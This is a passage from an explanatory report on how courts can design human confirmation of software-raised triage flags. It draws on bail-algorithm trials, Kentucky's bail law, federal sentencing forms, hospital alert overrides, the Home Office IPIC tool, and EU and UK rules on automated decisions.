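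People also reject good suggestions. According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. This mistake can do serious harm in triage. Suppose the invented court's reviewer rejects 70% of the false flags but also 10% of the true ones. She lets 1,296 cases move ahead, and the average wait for everyone else falls from 49.4 days without any check to about 47.3. But she also sends 96 urgent cases back to the slow queue, raising the number of urgent cases there from 240 to 336. Whether the court is better off with her depends on how much harm those 96 people suffer.

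Until a few years ago, studies of how risk scores affect judges used hypothetical cases or records in which nobody had controlled who saw a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what the researchers believe is the first randomised trial of these effects in a real court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

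From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A court employee assigned the numbers in order of arrival and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them, so the two groups were comparable. The first analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year of the experiment.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
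| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in about three out of four when it was shown. Because the difference was only 5.6 percentage points, most of the agreement can't be attributed to deference to the software. Seeing the recommendation moved some decisions towards bail and others towards release, so the share of people released hardly changed. The researchers also found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, though they treat this as preliminary.

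Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to test whether the decisions improved. This is hard to measure because nobody can see what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But chance determined which cases came with a score, so the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without one. They found no significant difference. Following the tool alone would have tended to give worse results than the judge's decisions, partly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

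A later trial in Utah is closer to a triage desk, because judges there decided from files alone, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or any lawyer. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests and found the judges much harsher than the tool. Of the people the tool would have released, judges set cash bail for about 80% when they did not see its recommendation and about 72% when they did. Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but judges still rejected most recommendations to release. These raw figures cannot show whether the judges' decisions or the tool's recommendations were right.

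Results like these may also depend on which judges took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a simulation that reassigned Dane County cases to imaginary judges with various biases, to see how much the estimated effect of the score would change. A court shouldn't assume that its clerks would respond as one county's judges did.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and conclude that it does not show judges relying too much on risk scores. In Virginia, for instance, the influence of a sentencing tool seems to have declined over time. These findings are less reassuring for triage than for bail and sentencing. A bail judge expects to decide each case and answer for the result, whereas a clerk with 35 flags to clear in a morning has less reason to resist a suggestion. Research on automation bias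 has also found that workload affects how people respond to automated systems.

The best reason to keep a reviewer is that she may have information the software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which some judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make good use of details in the case reports that the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges also had extra details, but they were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of how someone will behave. Green also mentions a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

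Extra information helps if it is relevant and the reviewer gives it the right weight. Reviewers have plenty of it in triage. For example, the clerk may have spoken to the tenant that morning, or she may see that a badly scanned "1" in the eviction date is really a "7". She loses this advantage if the court shows her only the software's summary of the case.

### What the reviewer sees

The trials in Dane County and Utah compared judges who saw a score with judges who didn't. They didn't test different ways of presenting the score, so they offer little direct guidance on designing the screen. The advice here is mostly inferred from how automation bias works.

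At a minimum, the reviewer needs to see what the flag would change, the reason for it, and the document or passage that reason is based on. The printout in Utah listed the inputs to the score and the events in the person's criminal history that produced them, so a judge could spot an event from somebody else's record. But a reviewer who checks only the inputs will tend to repeat the software's reasoning. The reviewer should also be able to open the rest of the file from the same screen, including notes of phone calls and anything that arrived after the software raised the flag.

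A score can mislead the person confirming a flag, because 0.87 looks like an 87% chance that the case is urgent when the true chance may be far from that. It would be more useful to tell them that six in ten flags of this type turn out to be wrong.

The person confirming a flag should also be asked whether intervening would help. Imai and colleagues argue in *Triage Score* that an ordinary risk score doesn't measure this, because it only predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. They divide defendants into those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those whom bail would keep from offending, those whom it would make worse, and those who would offend regardless.

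Urgency flags have the same gap. A tenant facing eviction in nine days gains a great deal from a hearing in five. If her landlord has dropped the eviction, she doesn't need an early hearing. If she needs two weeks to find a lawyer and the eviction is a month away, a hearing in five days could hurt her. The screen could therefore include two questions, "What harm would come during the usual 45-day wait?" and "Would an earlier hearing prevent it?"

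Ideally, the reviewer answers before she sees the flag. The software first opens the file and asks her for the date of the threatened harm and the hearing date she would choose. It saves her answers, then shows the flag and the reason for it, and lets her change them. The reason can still point her to a passage she missed, but the flag can't influence her first reading. The court can also compare her saved answers with her final decision when it checks whether confirmation is working.

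This order has a weakness. If only flagged cases reach her, she knows from the start that the software has marked each one as urgent. The court could mix in some unflagged cases, mainly so that she can no longer assume the answer. At six minutes each, two a day would take about 12 minutes at the invented court. She would also find about five missed urgent cases a year, since roughly one unflagged case in ninety is urgent. When a flag can recommend either of two changes, such as a move to a longer or a shorter track, the software can simply hide which one it recommends until she has answered.

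Asking for a reviewer's view before showing the flag takes time and adds little when the check is simple. A clerk who only has to confirm that a fee is missing can see the flag immediately. The court should ask for a view first only when flags call for judgment, especially high-level ones.

### What the reviewer can do

The reviewer should be able to change a flag as well as accept or reject it. The tenant who needs a lawyer may do best with a hearing in three weeks, rather than in the five days the software suggests or the usual 45. If the reviewer can only accept or reject the flag, she has to choose between two bad dates, and the record of her choice will be misleading.

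The reviewer will sometimes need to ask a party for a missing document or refer the case to a judge, but she could also use either option to put off a difficult case. A request for information should therefore have its own deadline, and a referral should go to a named judge who sees it the same day. The reviewer should also be able to raise a flag herself, because no other part of the confirmation step can help a case the software missed.

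The buttons can also encourage automation bias. If "accept" is already selected, or if the reviewer can accept twenty flags with one click, agreeing is easier than thinking about each flag. Accepting and rejecting should take the same number of clicks, and each should require an action reason, because a form that asks for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the software gives her a small incentive to agree.

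### Time and staffing

The previous section allowed the invented court's reviewer up to ten minutes for each urgency flag. If a good screen brings the average down to six, ten flags a day take her 60 minutes, or 240 hours over the year's 240 working days. Of the cases flagged that year, 960 are urgent, so the court uses 15 minutes of review for each urgent case flagged.

If the court wants to catch more of the 240 cases the software misses, it can lower the score at which a flag appears. The figures below for the lower thresholds are invented, but the pattern is typical because the strongest cases are flagged first and each further cut in the threshold finds fewer new ones.

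| Flags a day | Urgent cases flagged in a year | Recall | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 960 | 80% | 40% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 1,080 | 90% | 22.5% | 2 hours |
| 40 | 1,140 | 95% | 12% | 4 hours |

Going from ten flags a day to twenty takes another 240 hours of review a year and finds 120 more urgent cases, or two hours for each. Going from twenty to forty takes another 480 hours and finds only 60 more, or eight hours for each. Two hours of a clerk's time seems well worth spending to get someone a hearing before an eviction, but eight may be too many if the clerk could spend them helping people ask for an urgent hearing themselves.

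The main danger is that the court lowers the threshold without adding staff. If the reviewer still has only an hour, she can spend 90 seconds on each of the forty flags. Because nearly nine in ten flags are now false, she may well start rejecting them by habit, including the true ones.

The person confirming flags doesn't have to spend the same time on each one. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of an eye disease from photographs. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm had one of about 4%. When the researchers left some photographs to the algorithm and had the doctors spend the time saved on the rest, the overall error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so the doctors' effort did more good on the others.

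A court shouldn't copy the practice of giving some cases no human attention, because a person needs to review any flag at the medium level or above that changes the queue. There is also no agreed answer on urgency of the kind a panel of eye doctors can supply. The court can still divide the reviewer's hour unevenly. If four of the ten flags rest on a clear, dated eviction notice and take three minutes each, the reviewer has eight minutes for each of the other six.

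Some days will be much busier than average. If flags arrive at random, about 20 days a year will bring 15 or more, which means at least an hour and a half of work. Weekend filings can make Mondays busier, as the Texas courts found. If the reviewer takes two weeks off without cover, 100 flags will be waiting when she returns, about 40 of them on urgent cases. The court needs a named deputy with the same training and powers.

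The confirmation step also needs a limit on how long a flag can wait. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decision-making in the UK, lists timeliness among the requirements for human review. One working day is a reasonable limit for most urgency flags, because it adds only a day to a five-day wait. If the documents give an earlier date of harm, the flag should be reviewed before that date. Complexity flags can wait a week, as long as the court hasn't yet set a timetable that the flag would disrupt.

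### If nobody acts

Even with a deputy and a time limit, some flags will go unanswered. For these, the court's default can be to change nothing until someone confirms the flag, to let the flag take effect provisionally until someone reviews it, or to let the flag expire.

| If nobody acts | Flags that speed a case up | Flags that slow or divert a case |
|---|---|---|
| No change until confirmed | Other cases keep their places, but an urgent case stays in the ordinary queue | The case continues as normal, though a complex one may get too short a hearing |
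| Provisional effect | The urgent party has some protection, but false flags take effect too | A party loses time or a suitable track although nobody has decided that she should |
| Automatic expiry | A true flag disappears unread | Often harmless if a judge can still move the case later, but dangerous if the flag protects someone |

For urgency flags, "no change until confirmed" is the fairest default for other parties but a bad one for the tenant. Her case looks the same as every other case in the queue, so nobody notices that its review is overdue. The court can reduce this risk by passing the flag to the deputy when the time limit runs out, and then to a duty judge if the deputy doesn't decide. The flag still has no effect until someone confirms it.

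A reviewer can undo a flag's provisional effect, but in practice only for a short time. Once the parties have a notice of hearing, rejecting the flag means cancelling a date that people have planned around. Suppose the invented court gave every flagged case a slot on arrival. Six of the day's ten flags would be false, and if the reviewer rejected them too late to offer the slots to anyone else, the court would lose 6 of its 100 hearings a day. It would work better for the court to keep a few slots free and let the software hold one when a case's documents show that serious harm would come before the next possible review. The software would send no notice and move nobody who already has a date.

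Automatic expiry is the worst choice for urgency flags. It also makes the court look efficient, because the queue of unanswered flags is always short.

If a flag would slow a case or send it elsewhere, the case should usually wait on its ordinary route until someone confirms the flag. A claim with an unconfirmed complexity flag can stay on its normal track, and the judge can move it later if it proves complex. Letting such flags expire does little harm, although the court should record expired flags, since a large number of them means that it has too few reviewers. Giving the flags provisional effect is much worse, because a party may spend months on a slower track without knowing that no one chose it for her.

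Some diverting flags protect a person who isn't asking the court for anything. An alert about a guardian's accounts may inconvenience the guardian, but if it expires, the person whose money is at risk loses the protection. If nobody answers an alert of this kind, it should go to someone more senior.

The court also has to define "no change." In Matthias's specification, the automated process stops until a person acts, so a case with an unanswered flag may stall. A defective filing can also stall if it stays out of the record while it waits for a clerk. The default is neutral only if the case continues along its ordinary route and a filing keeps its arrival date.

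### What European and British law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must either build in the means for this or identify measures for the user, here the court, to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which discusses these duties for employers, stresses that oversight must be substantive, not merely procedural. These duties do not apply yet, nor do the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

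Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to confirm each output before it takes effect. The exception is for some biometric identification systems, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. So a court could perhaps comply with Article 14 while letting urgency flags take effect immediately, if a competent person could spot and reverse the bad ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation would still limit what the court could do.

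In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with new provisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

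The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. A solely automated decision with a significant effect cannot use it unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets narrower conditions, including a substantial public interest. An urgency flag based on a tenant's medical letter could fall under this rule if it took effect without a real review.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers can do so by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, sets out its view in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

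- assess the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the court should keep a record of how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The court can still check only a sample of low-level flags, which don't significantly affect anyone.

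The ICO also says that the review must come before the organisation applies the decision. This is a problem for flags that take effect provisionally, before anyone reviews them. If a flag puts a case on a slower track on Monday and a clerk reviews it on Thursday, the clerk was not involved in the decision that applied for those three days. Whether that decision would legally count as solely automated with a significant effect depends on how seriously the delay affected the party.

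Sorting people by urgency can count as automated decision-making. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software places incoming patients in urgency categories based on their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. The hospital is using automated decision-making if it triages patients by those categories without meaningful human involvement.

The draft goes further than the seven policies in Green's survey that ask for meaningful involvement, none of which defines the term precisely. Green would probably still object that a good check requires authority and training, but that having them doesn't show that the reviewer catches errors. The Utah judges felt free to disagree with the tool, but this alone doesn't show that their decisions were better.

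Courts should treat the guidance as provisional. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account in relevant proceedings, is not expected to take effect until 2027. On 9 November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. The ICO also cannot supervise courts acting in a judicial capacity, so where listing is a judicial function, as in the Crown Court, the judiciary will largely have to decide for itself whether its reviewers meet the standard.

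## What happens when officials must record reasons

In the confirmation step, the reviewer gives an action reason whether she accepts, changes or rejects a flag. This takes time away from reading files, so a court should know what the practice achieves. The closest evidence comes from bail, sentencing, hospital prescribing and immigration enforcement, where officials already have to explain some decisions.

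Having to record reasons can make a reviewer look at the file again before she rejects a flag. The recorded reasons can also help a party, an auditor or a senior judge find out later why a case moved. But if only rejections need a reason, the extra work can steer reviewers towards accepting flags.

Requiring officials to record reasons may deter only careless overrides, or it may be a burden that deters good ones too. Both effects reduce the number of overrides, so to tell them apart, researchers have to judge the quality of the decisions as well as count the overrides. Few studies of courts do this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk tools, but that there is little evidence on when their overrides improve a decision and when they make it worse.

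### Kentucky's bail law

On 8 June 2011, Kentucky changed how its judges set bail. After an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the court used 12 yes-or-no questions to score the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, usually within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge set bail in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

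Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the law changed. The new law added a recommendation that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

In practice, a judge who departed from the recommendation only had to say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". Accounts of the law often describe this requirement as having to give a reason, as *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* does in the Kentucky Law Journal.

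The duty to write reasons down is narrower. In the text published by Justia (2011), a judge must issue a written order when she refuses release under a scheme that credits defendants for days spent in jail. FindLaw's January 2025 version sets the credit at $100 a day towards bail and keeps the same duty. It doesn't require written reasons for the more common decision to set money bail for someone the tool rates as low risk. A companion section on certain drug charges, also on Justia, requires a written order when a judge refuses release. For most defendants, then, Kentucky is evidence of what happens when a judge can override the tool with one spoken phrase.

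*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. It compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation under a June 2011 law, with high-risk cases, which did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half. High-risk cases showed no similar rise.

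She also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the one with 13 got a recommendation. After the law took effect, being just below the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 13.7 percentage points. The gap was already 6.1 percentage points before June 2011, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because people just below the line were less likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, which is again an increase of almost half, on a base of 16%.

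The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have been learning it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted it in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for the rest lowers the 7.6 points to 6.2. She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who scored zero. Judges can usually see without a tool that these people are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by 14 or 15 points. One weakness is that she has less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March.

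### Why the judges changed their decisions

The law added no information about the defendant, so it should have made little difference if the tool influenced judges only by informing them. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient, as when someone she releases commits a crime. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for a man who couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if he had been released. After the 2011 law, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could say that she had followed the legislature's recommendation. The figures fit this explanation, but they don't measure what judges feared.

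The Kentucky data also can't separate the effect of requiring a reason from the effect of the recommendation, because both began on the same day and applied to the same cases. An experiment could have separated them through random assignment, as the Dane County trial did with cases that had a score and cases that didn't, but Kentucky had no judges who received a recommendation and could ignore it without giving a reason. Since giving a reason took only a few words on the phone, the recommendation itself probably accounted for most of the effect.

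Judges still often overrode the recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that the median judge followed it for only 37% of them. The share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

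This smaller effect is consistent with Albright's because she counted decisions not to require money, while the 63% and 67% figures include everyone who left jail, even those who paid. Some defendants who benefited from the recommendation would probably have paid and left jail without it. The change may also have been temporary. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier study of the same law, Stevenson found that its effects wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

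Many of the judges who overrode the tool may have accepted its score but disagreed with the policy. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, so the legislature was asking for far more releases than judges had been granting. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of everything below 14. A court that lowers the threshold for an urgency flag could see similar overrides, and it could not tell from a phrase like "flight risk" whether an official disagreed with the score or the policy.

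Such a phrase is poor evidence anyway, because it repeats the legal test and could apply to almost anyone, so a later reader learns nothing about the defendant. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky Legislature tried to address this in the drug cases by calling for reasons "specific to the defendant".

### Different results for Black and white defendants

The recommendation was the same for everyone at a given risk level, but Albright found that it raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated the two groups similarly at the same risk levels. Afterwards, white defendants with low or moderate scores were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

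Differences between judges accounted for most of the racial gap in the law's effect. When Albright let the estimated effect vary by judge, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. For every 10 points by which the Black share of a judge's defendants was higher, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points smaller. Judges in more racially mixed places may have thought that the recommendation gave them less political protection, but other differences between judges or counties could produce the same pattern.

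A duty to give reasons did not prevent this gap, and the reasons would not have revealed it. If one judge cited "flight risk" in a third of her cases and another cited it in two-thirds, each judge's record would still have looked normal. Albright found the gap by linking each decision to the judge, the score and the defendant's race. An official's override of a recommendation can therefore be better evidence than her stated reason, if the court can compare her with her colleagues.

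Bail decisions in Kentucky resembled court triage in several ways. The judge had a few minutes to decide, worked with a category produced by a tool, and did not have the defendant in front of her. But Albright notes that bail is not in fixed supply. A judge can release every defendant without making anyone wait, whereas a court that hears one case sooner has to hear others later.

Judges in Kentucky also had a reason to reject the recommendation, because they feared making a visible mistake. With an urgency flag, that same fear gives a reviewer who is in doubt good reason to accept, and the flag gives her an excuse for doing so.

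### Reason forms in federal sentencing

The federal courts in the United States have collected coded reasons on a much larger scale. Sentencing guidelines set a sentencing range in months, based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), but judges must still calculate the range and explain the sentence in open court. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3553(c), judges who go outside the range must also state the specific reason on a form made up mostly of tick boxes, with some space for comments.

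Courts have 30 days after the judgment to send their records to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. The Commission receives the form recording the judge's reasons in the great majority of cases, so missing forms are not the main problem. With these forms, it can count the reasons for departures from the guidelines nationwide, which it could not do from transcripts.

The entries are more complete than informative. Many of the boxes repeat considerations that judges must by law weigh in every case, such as the nature of the offence, the defendant's history and the need for deterrence, and these are among the reasons judges give most often. A tick in one of these boxes shows that the judge went outside the range, but not what was unusual about the defendant. A revision in the mid-2010s added narrower boxes, including ones for age, addiction and mental condition. These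 are more informative, although a judge can tick several at once and the form doesn't show which mattered most. Courts also keep the form out of the public file, so outsiders can't check the reason given in any individual case.

A form can satisfy the law while explaining very little. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), a prisoner whose sentencing guideline range had fallen asked for 108 months, the bottom of the new range. The judge gave him 114, certifying on a standard form that he had considered the request and the relevant factors. The prisoner objected that nobody could tell why he had been given the extra six months. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to three, relying partly on what the judge had said at the original hearing. Few triage decisions have an earlier hearing that could supply the reasons, so a reviewer's code may be the only explanation.

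Experience with the forms gives little support to the idea that having to record reasons restrains judges. Judges had to explain departures both before and after *Booker*. About 72% of sentences fell within the guideline range in the year before the guidelines began to lose their binding force, but fewer than half did by 2016. This comparison is imperfect because prosecutors had asked for some of the lower sentences and the mix of cases also changed. Still, departures became much more common even though judges had to explain them throughout, so the guidelines' binding force and the risk of reversal on appeal had probably restrained judges more than the paperwork did.

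The duty to give written reasons also applies mainly to judges who disagree with the range, so it does little to catch errors in the range itself. Albright describes a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which found that when a calculation error made the guideline recommendation too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. A judge who follows a wrong recommendation believes her decision is ordinary, so a duty to explain only unusual decisions won't prompt her to check the arithmetic.

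A sentencing judge has a detailed report on the defendant and hears from lawyers on both sides. If judges' reasons remain vague under those conditions, a court shouldn't expect a clerk with six minutes for each flag to write better ones.

### Dismissed alerts in hospitals

Doctors using hospital prescribing software work at a pace closer to a court clerk's. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another medicine. Many systems then ask for a reason before the doctor can dismiss the warning. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode warnings at rates of 49% to 96%.

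Whether overriding a warning is careless depends on the warning. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient care. Clinicians had overridden just over half of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% to be appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings, many of which evidently had little use, but only 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function. A single override rate for the whole system would have hidden this difference, just as a single rate for all of a court's flags would combine those for missing fees with those for evictions.

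Clinicians who dismissed drug interaction warnings often did not do the monitoring they gave as their reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Sarah Slight and colleagues examined 496 dismissed warnings from the 62 primary care clinicians who dismissed such warnings most. Reviewers considered 68% of the dismissals appropriate. In 121 of those, the clinician's recorded reason was that he would monitor the patient as recommended, but the patients' records showed monitoring in only 43. The clinicians may have intended to do it, and the sample came from people who dismissed unusually many warnings. But a reason that promises future action is only evidence of an intention, so somebody has to check whether the action followed.

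Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee that people give one. Amy Grizzle and colleagues studied six medical centres for American veterans in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007). The software required a reason for dismissing the most serious warnings, yet 53% of the responses amounted to no reason. The researchers rated only 20% of the responses as useful to the pharmacist who had to check the order.

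A randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing provides better evidence that having to record reasons can restrain decisions. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested several ways to stop clinicians in 47 practices from prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't treat. In one of them, the software prompted clinicians to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the software added a note to the record that no justification had been given.

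Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in practices with this prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without it, so the researchers credited the prompt with a reduction of about 7 percentage points. A 2017 follow-up by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that within a year of the prompt being switched off, the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, close to the rate in practices that had never had it.

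This is the clearest sign in any of the four settings that having to give a reason can improve decisions, but not all the conditions that made it work carry over to a court. The clinicians wrote their reasons in their own words, and colleagues could read them. More importantly, the prompt appeared only when they were about to do something that was nearly always wrong. The pause to reconsider and the effort of writing a reason both discouraged that mistake, so it didn't matter much which of them changed the clinician's mind. In the invented court, six out of ten urgency flags are false, so requiring reasons only for rejections would make the right decision harder more often than the wrong one.

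Making software's warnings much harder to override can do harm even when the software is usually right. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing a particular antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. By that measure alone, the alert would have looked successful, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

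### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The British Home Office has used a tool that required little explanation from officials unless they disagreed with it. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue and what they should do next. The Guardian described its manuals and impact assessments in November 2024, after the campaign group Privacy International obtained them under freedom of information law. Officials who rejected a recommendation reportedly had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who agreed could click "accept" and confirm that they had updated the case on other systems.

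Privacy International worried that officials would simply approve what IPIC recommended. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning, that it helps staff to prioritise their work, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. This doesn't settle the worry, because the pressure to approve comes from the two buttons and would be the same whether the recommendation came from a fixed rule, a statistical model or a colleague's note.

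The Guardian described the screen but reported no measurement of what officials did with it. To show that the design changed decisions, the Home Office would have to ask for a reason on both buttons in some offices, keep the old screen in others, and have experienced staff check a sample of cases from each. Without such a test, IPIC shows that a department can easily build the imbalance, but the size of its effect is unknown. IPIC is still the closest of the four settings to court triage, because its users work through a queue that software has helped to arrange.

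Requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with a flag is reasonable if the software is nearly always right. Overrides are then rare and interesting, and explanations for thousands of routine acceptances would waste time and fill the record with stock phrases. Kentucky and the federal courts also require more explanation for departures. But flags for rare events usually aren't that accurate.

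Suppose the invented court copies the IPIC screen and each written reason takes two minutes. A reviewer who judges every flag correctly rejects six a day, so she spends 12 minutes of her hour explaining correct decisions. Now suppose she is short of time and accepts one in four of the false flags to avoid the form. Over a year she lets through 360 false flags along with the 960 true ones. The average wait for everyone else is then about 47.3 days, compared with 46.7 if she had rejected every false flag.

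The damage to the record is worse than the delay. An auditor would find reasons for her 1,080 rejections, all of them correct, but none for her 1,320 acceptances, which include all 360 of her mistakes.

If the court required a code on both buttons and each took a minute to choose, the reviewer would spend 10 minutes a day on reasons instead of 12, and accepting would no longer be the faster choice. The hospital studies suggest she might still choose a code without thinking. But if she accepts a flag with a code meaning "eviction date falls before the ordinary hearing date", the auditor can check that against the eviction notice.

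## Writing the list of reason codes

A court needs two sets of codes, one for why the software raised a flag and one for why the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected it. A single set would mix up these reasons, which can differ when the software raises a correct flag for the wrong reason.

Suppose the software flags a case because the tenant's letter mentions an eviction date. The reviewer finds that the landlord has withdrawn the eviction notice, but she accepts the flag because a doctor's report says the flat has no heating and the tenant's baby is ill. If the court records "eviction" as the flag reason and "health" as the action reason, an auditor can see that the software relied on a withdrawn notice and missed the doctor's report. The auditor couldn't see both errors if the court recorded only one reason.

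The pair of codes also helps the court decide what to fix. Suppose 300 of the invented court's 2,400 flags a year rest on a loss of heating or power, and the reviewer rejects 200 of them. The flag reason shows that the software does badly with these cases, but not why. If most of the rejections carry a code for a threat that has ended, the software is probably missing later letters in the file, which the supplier can work on. If most carry a code for harm that would come after the ordinary hearing, the supplier can make the software ignore distant dates.

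The software should save the flag reason when it raises the flag, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. A reviewer who thinks the flag reason is wrong can say so in her action reason. If she corrected the flag reason instead, the software would look more accurate than it was.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. "Urgency score above the threshold" would be just as uninformative as a reason for flagging a court case.

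The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

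Some lenders combine a score with an employee's judgment, as a confirmation step does. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons given must come from the score. If the application passes scoring but an employee refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and the employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both. A triage flag that needs confirmation always falls in this middle range, which is another reason to record both kinds of reason.

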